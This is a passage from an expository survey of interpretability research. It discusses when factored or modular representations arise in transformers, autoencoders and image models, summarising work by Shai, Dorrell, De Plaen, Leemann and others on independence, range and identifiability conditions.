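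In the next experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the sub-token from one process determined the rules for how the next one changed state. This made the processes dependent, but the tokens revealed all the sub-tokens, so the beliefs about each process still updated separately. Ten dimensions explained 95% of the variance, and linear regression again recovered all five sets of beliefs. Neither result shows that the subspaces were orthogonal in this case.

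The chain also shows how this condition differs from the independence that ISA looks for. Beliefs are functions of the text, so beliefs about two linked processes can vary together as the text varies. ISA would group them, and NDM would merge their subspaces if their mutual information exceeded its threshold. But a model could still store and update them separately without losing accuracy.

Shai and colleagues then broke the condition by replacing some tokens at random. Suppose two fair coin tosses determine a token, and half the time a random token replaces it. If we see the token for two heads, the probability that both tosses were heads is 0.625. Each toss separately has a 0.75 probability of being heads, and the product of the two is 0.5625. The beliefs about the two tosses are therefore dependent, and a factored representation can't store that dependence. It arises because learning that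 the token is correct about one toss makes it more likely to be the original token, and so more likely to be correct about the other.

When noise replaced up to half the tokens, models still reached a stage with about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 5% of tokens or fewer replaced, the models changed little after that. At 10% and above, the number of dimensions grew later in training, as the models learned more of the links between processes.

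Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factored representations even when these make predictions worse. The order of learning supports this, but the separate beliefs may simply provide most of the improvement in prediction, in which case the model would learn them first without any special preference for factors. Counting the dimensions needed for 95% of the variance can also miss links stored along low-variance directions. The models were small and trained on artificial data, so how closely natural text approximates the condition remains open.

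### Which combinations occur?

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) find that whether single neurons encode single factors depends less on how often each combination of factor values occurs than on which combinations occur at all.

Their theory is about a linear autoencoder whose neurons can't have negative activity. The autoencoder must reconstruct the sources exactly while minimizing its energy, which is the average squared activity plus a penalty on the squared weights. Because activity can't be negative, each neuron needs a baseline large enough to offset its lowest input.

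Consider two uncorrelated sources with mean zero. A mixed neuron computes s₁ + s₂ + b, where b is the baseline, while two separate neurons compute s₁ + b₁ and s₂ + b₂. The parts of the energy that come from the sources' variances are the same in both cases, so mixing saves energy if

b² < b₁² + b₂².

If both sources can reach their minimums at the same time, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of b₁ + b₂, whose square is larger than b₁² + b₂². If they can't, a smaller baseline may be enough.

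The square and the diamond from the first section fall on opposite sides of this condition. For two independent uniform sources, b₁ and b₂ are each √3 and b is 2√3, so mixing raises the squared-baseline term from 6 to 12. For their scaled sum and difference, u and v, b₁ and b₂ are each √6. But u and v never reach their minima together, so b is also √6, and mixing lowers the term from 12 to 6. The mixed neurons would respond to u + v and u − v, which are the original sources.

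The full theorem includes correlations. With the sources centred, and each one's sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum, the best representation has one source per neuron exactly when

(min w·s)² + Σ wᵢwⱼE[sᵢsⱼ] > Σ (wᵢ min sᵢ)²

for every set of weights w that mixes two or more sources. The first sum is over pairs with i ≠ j, and the minima are over the data. Dorrell and colleagues show that this always holds if every pair of sources reaches all four corners of its range, even if the sources are strongly correlated. Spelling and sport meet this condition, since all four combinations occur, so this network would encode them separately despite their correlation of 0.6.

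In simulations, removing a single data point at a corner was enough to change the best representation from separate to mixed neurons. Dorrell and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks, for which they have no theorem. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained it and where in that region it was. Removing corners from the set of combinations made the neurons much more mixed. Correlations that kept the corners caused less mixing, even when the two variables were equally dependent. Without the limits on activity and weights, the network didn't separate the variables even when they were independent.

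The same idea may explain why two studies of grid cells, which encode an animal's position, reached different results. Both recorded the cells while animals searched for rewards. The cells mixed position with reward in the study where rewards had fixed locations, but encoded only position in the study that also included sessions with randomly placed rewards. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks on rooms of both kinds and found that neurons mixed position with reward only when every room had fixed rewards.

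They also describe how dependence can mislead whoever labels the neurons. They simulated a network that tracked three objects with correlated positions, using separate neurons for each. If an experimenter knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third would seem to respond to both. Labeling the components of a language model carries the same risk, because a component that seems to combine two properties may represent a third that nobody has considered.

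Several of the theory's assumptions limit how well it applies to language models. A transformer's residual stream can have negative values, so the energy argument applies more directly to neurons that set negative values to zero. The theory also assumes exact reconstruction, so even very rare combinations affect the representation. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some reconstruction error, the representation ignored very rare combinations.

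### Can a weaker condition replace independence?

Since real factors are often dependent, researchers have proposed several conditions to replace independence. One option is to tolerate some dependence. In *Adversarial Dependence Minimization*, De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) train small networks to predict each entry of a code from the others, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. They point out that this can remove too much dependence. If a dataset contains equal numbers of red squares, green triangles and blue triangles, the probability of a green triangle is 1/3, but independence would require 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. A code that represents both colour and shape must therefore contain some dependence. Their alternative version stops reducing dependence once the prediction error reaches a chosen threshold, but the right threshold depends on how dependent the true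 factors are, which we usually don't know.

A more specific proposal is independent support, which requires that any value of one factor can occur with any value of another but doesn't restrict how often each combination occurs. Dorrell and colleagues agree with earlier work by Roth and others that this is the more meaningful kind of independence for separating variables. It gives the right answer for spelling and sport. All four combinations of the two properties occur, but their sum and difference are never both nonzero, so the condition rules out the sum and difference, which whitening would select.

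However, it gives no information when the factors have no limits. Two correlated Gaussian variables can take any pair of values, and so can any other pair of linearly independent combinations of them. When the factors do have limits, the relevant combinations of extreme values may be too rare to observe. If two independent features each reach their extreme on one input in 1,000, they do so together on only one in a million.

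Many combinations are also impossible in text. A token can't be both "lion" and "tiger", and it can't be "lion" without beginning with L. The nested features that are prone to absorption therefore violate independent support too. This condition seems better suited to properties such as language and topic, which can combine freely even if some combinations are uncommon.

Another approach relies on the factors' effects rather than their distribution. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) consider how to find concepts in a trained image model. In one example, a classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern because most jack-o'-lanterns in its training images have dark backgrounds. Since darkness and jack-o'-lanterns are correlated, neither PCA nor ICA is guaranteed to separate them.

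Leemann and colleagues' first condition, disjoint mechanisms, is that small changes in different factors affect different pixels. For example, changing a bird's wing and its head alters separate parts of the picture. The weaker condition, independent mechanisms, requires only that the changes are perpendicular, like the restriction on nonlinear mixing discussed earlier. We then look for reading directions whose gradients with respect to the pixels are disjoint or perpendicular. Leemann and colleagues prove that these conditions can identify factors up to order and scale, even if the factors are dependent or Gaussian. They report up to 29% better alignment with the true factors than competing methods.

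The proofs also assume that the representation is an invertible linear function of the factors and that it ignores any change in the image that the factors can't produce. The first assumption rules out superposition. The conditions on the factors' effects are plausible for parts of an object but less so for lighting, which changes almost every pixel. In text, language and topic affect many of the same words, so their effects aren't disjoint. Tokens are also discrete, so we would have to define a small change in a sentence before we could ask whether two such changes are perpendicular.

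Pairs of inputs that differ in only one factor offer more direct evidence. Träuble and colleagues gave some of their models such pairs of images, without indicating which factor had changed. The pairs followed the correlations in the dataset, so they contained no unusual combinations of factors, but the models were still much better disentangled and often had perfect scores. The word pairs that Park and colleagues used to estimate concept directions are similar evidence for text. But someone has to construct or find the pairs, so the method can separate only factors that we already know how to vary or that happen to change one at a time in the data.
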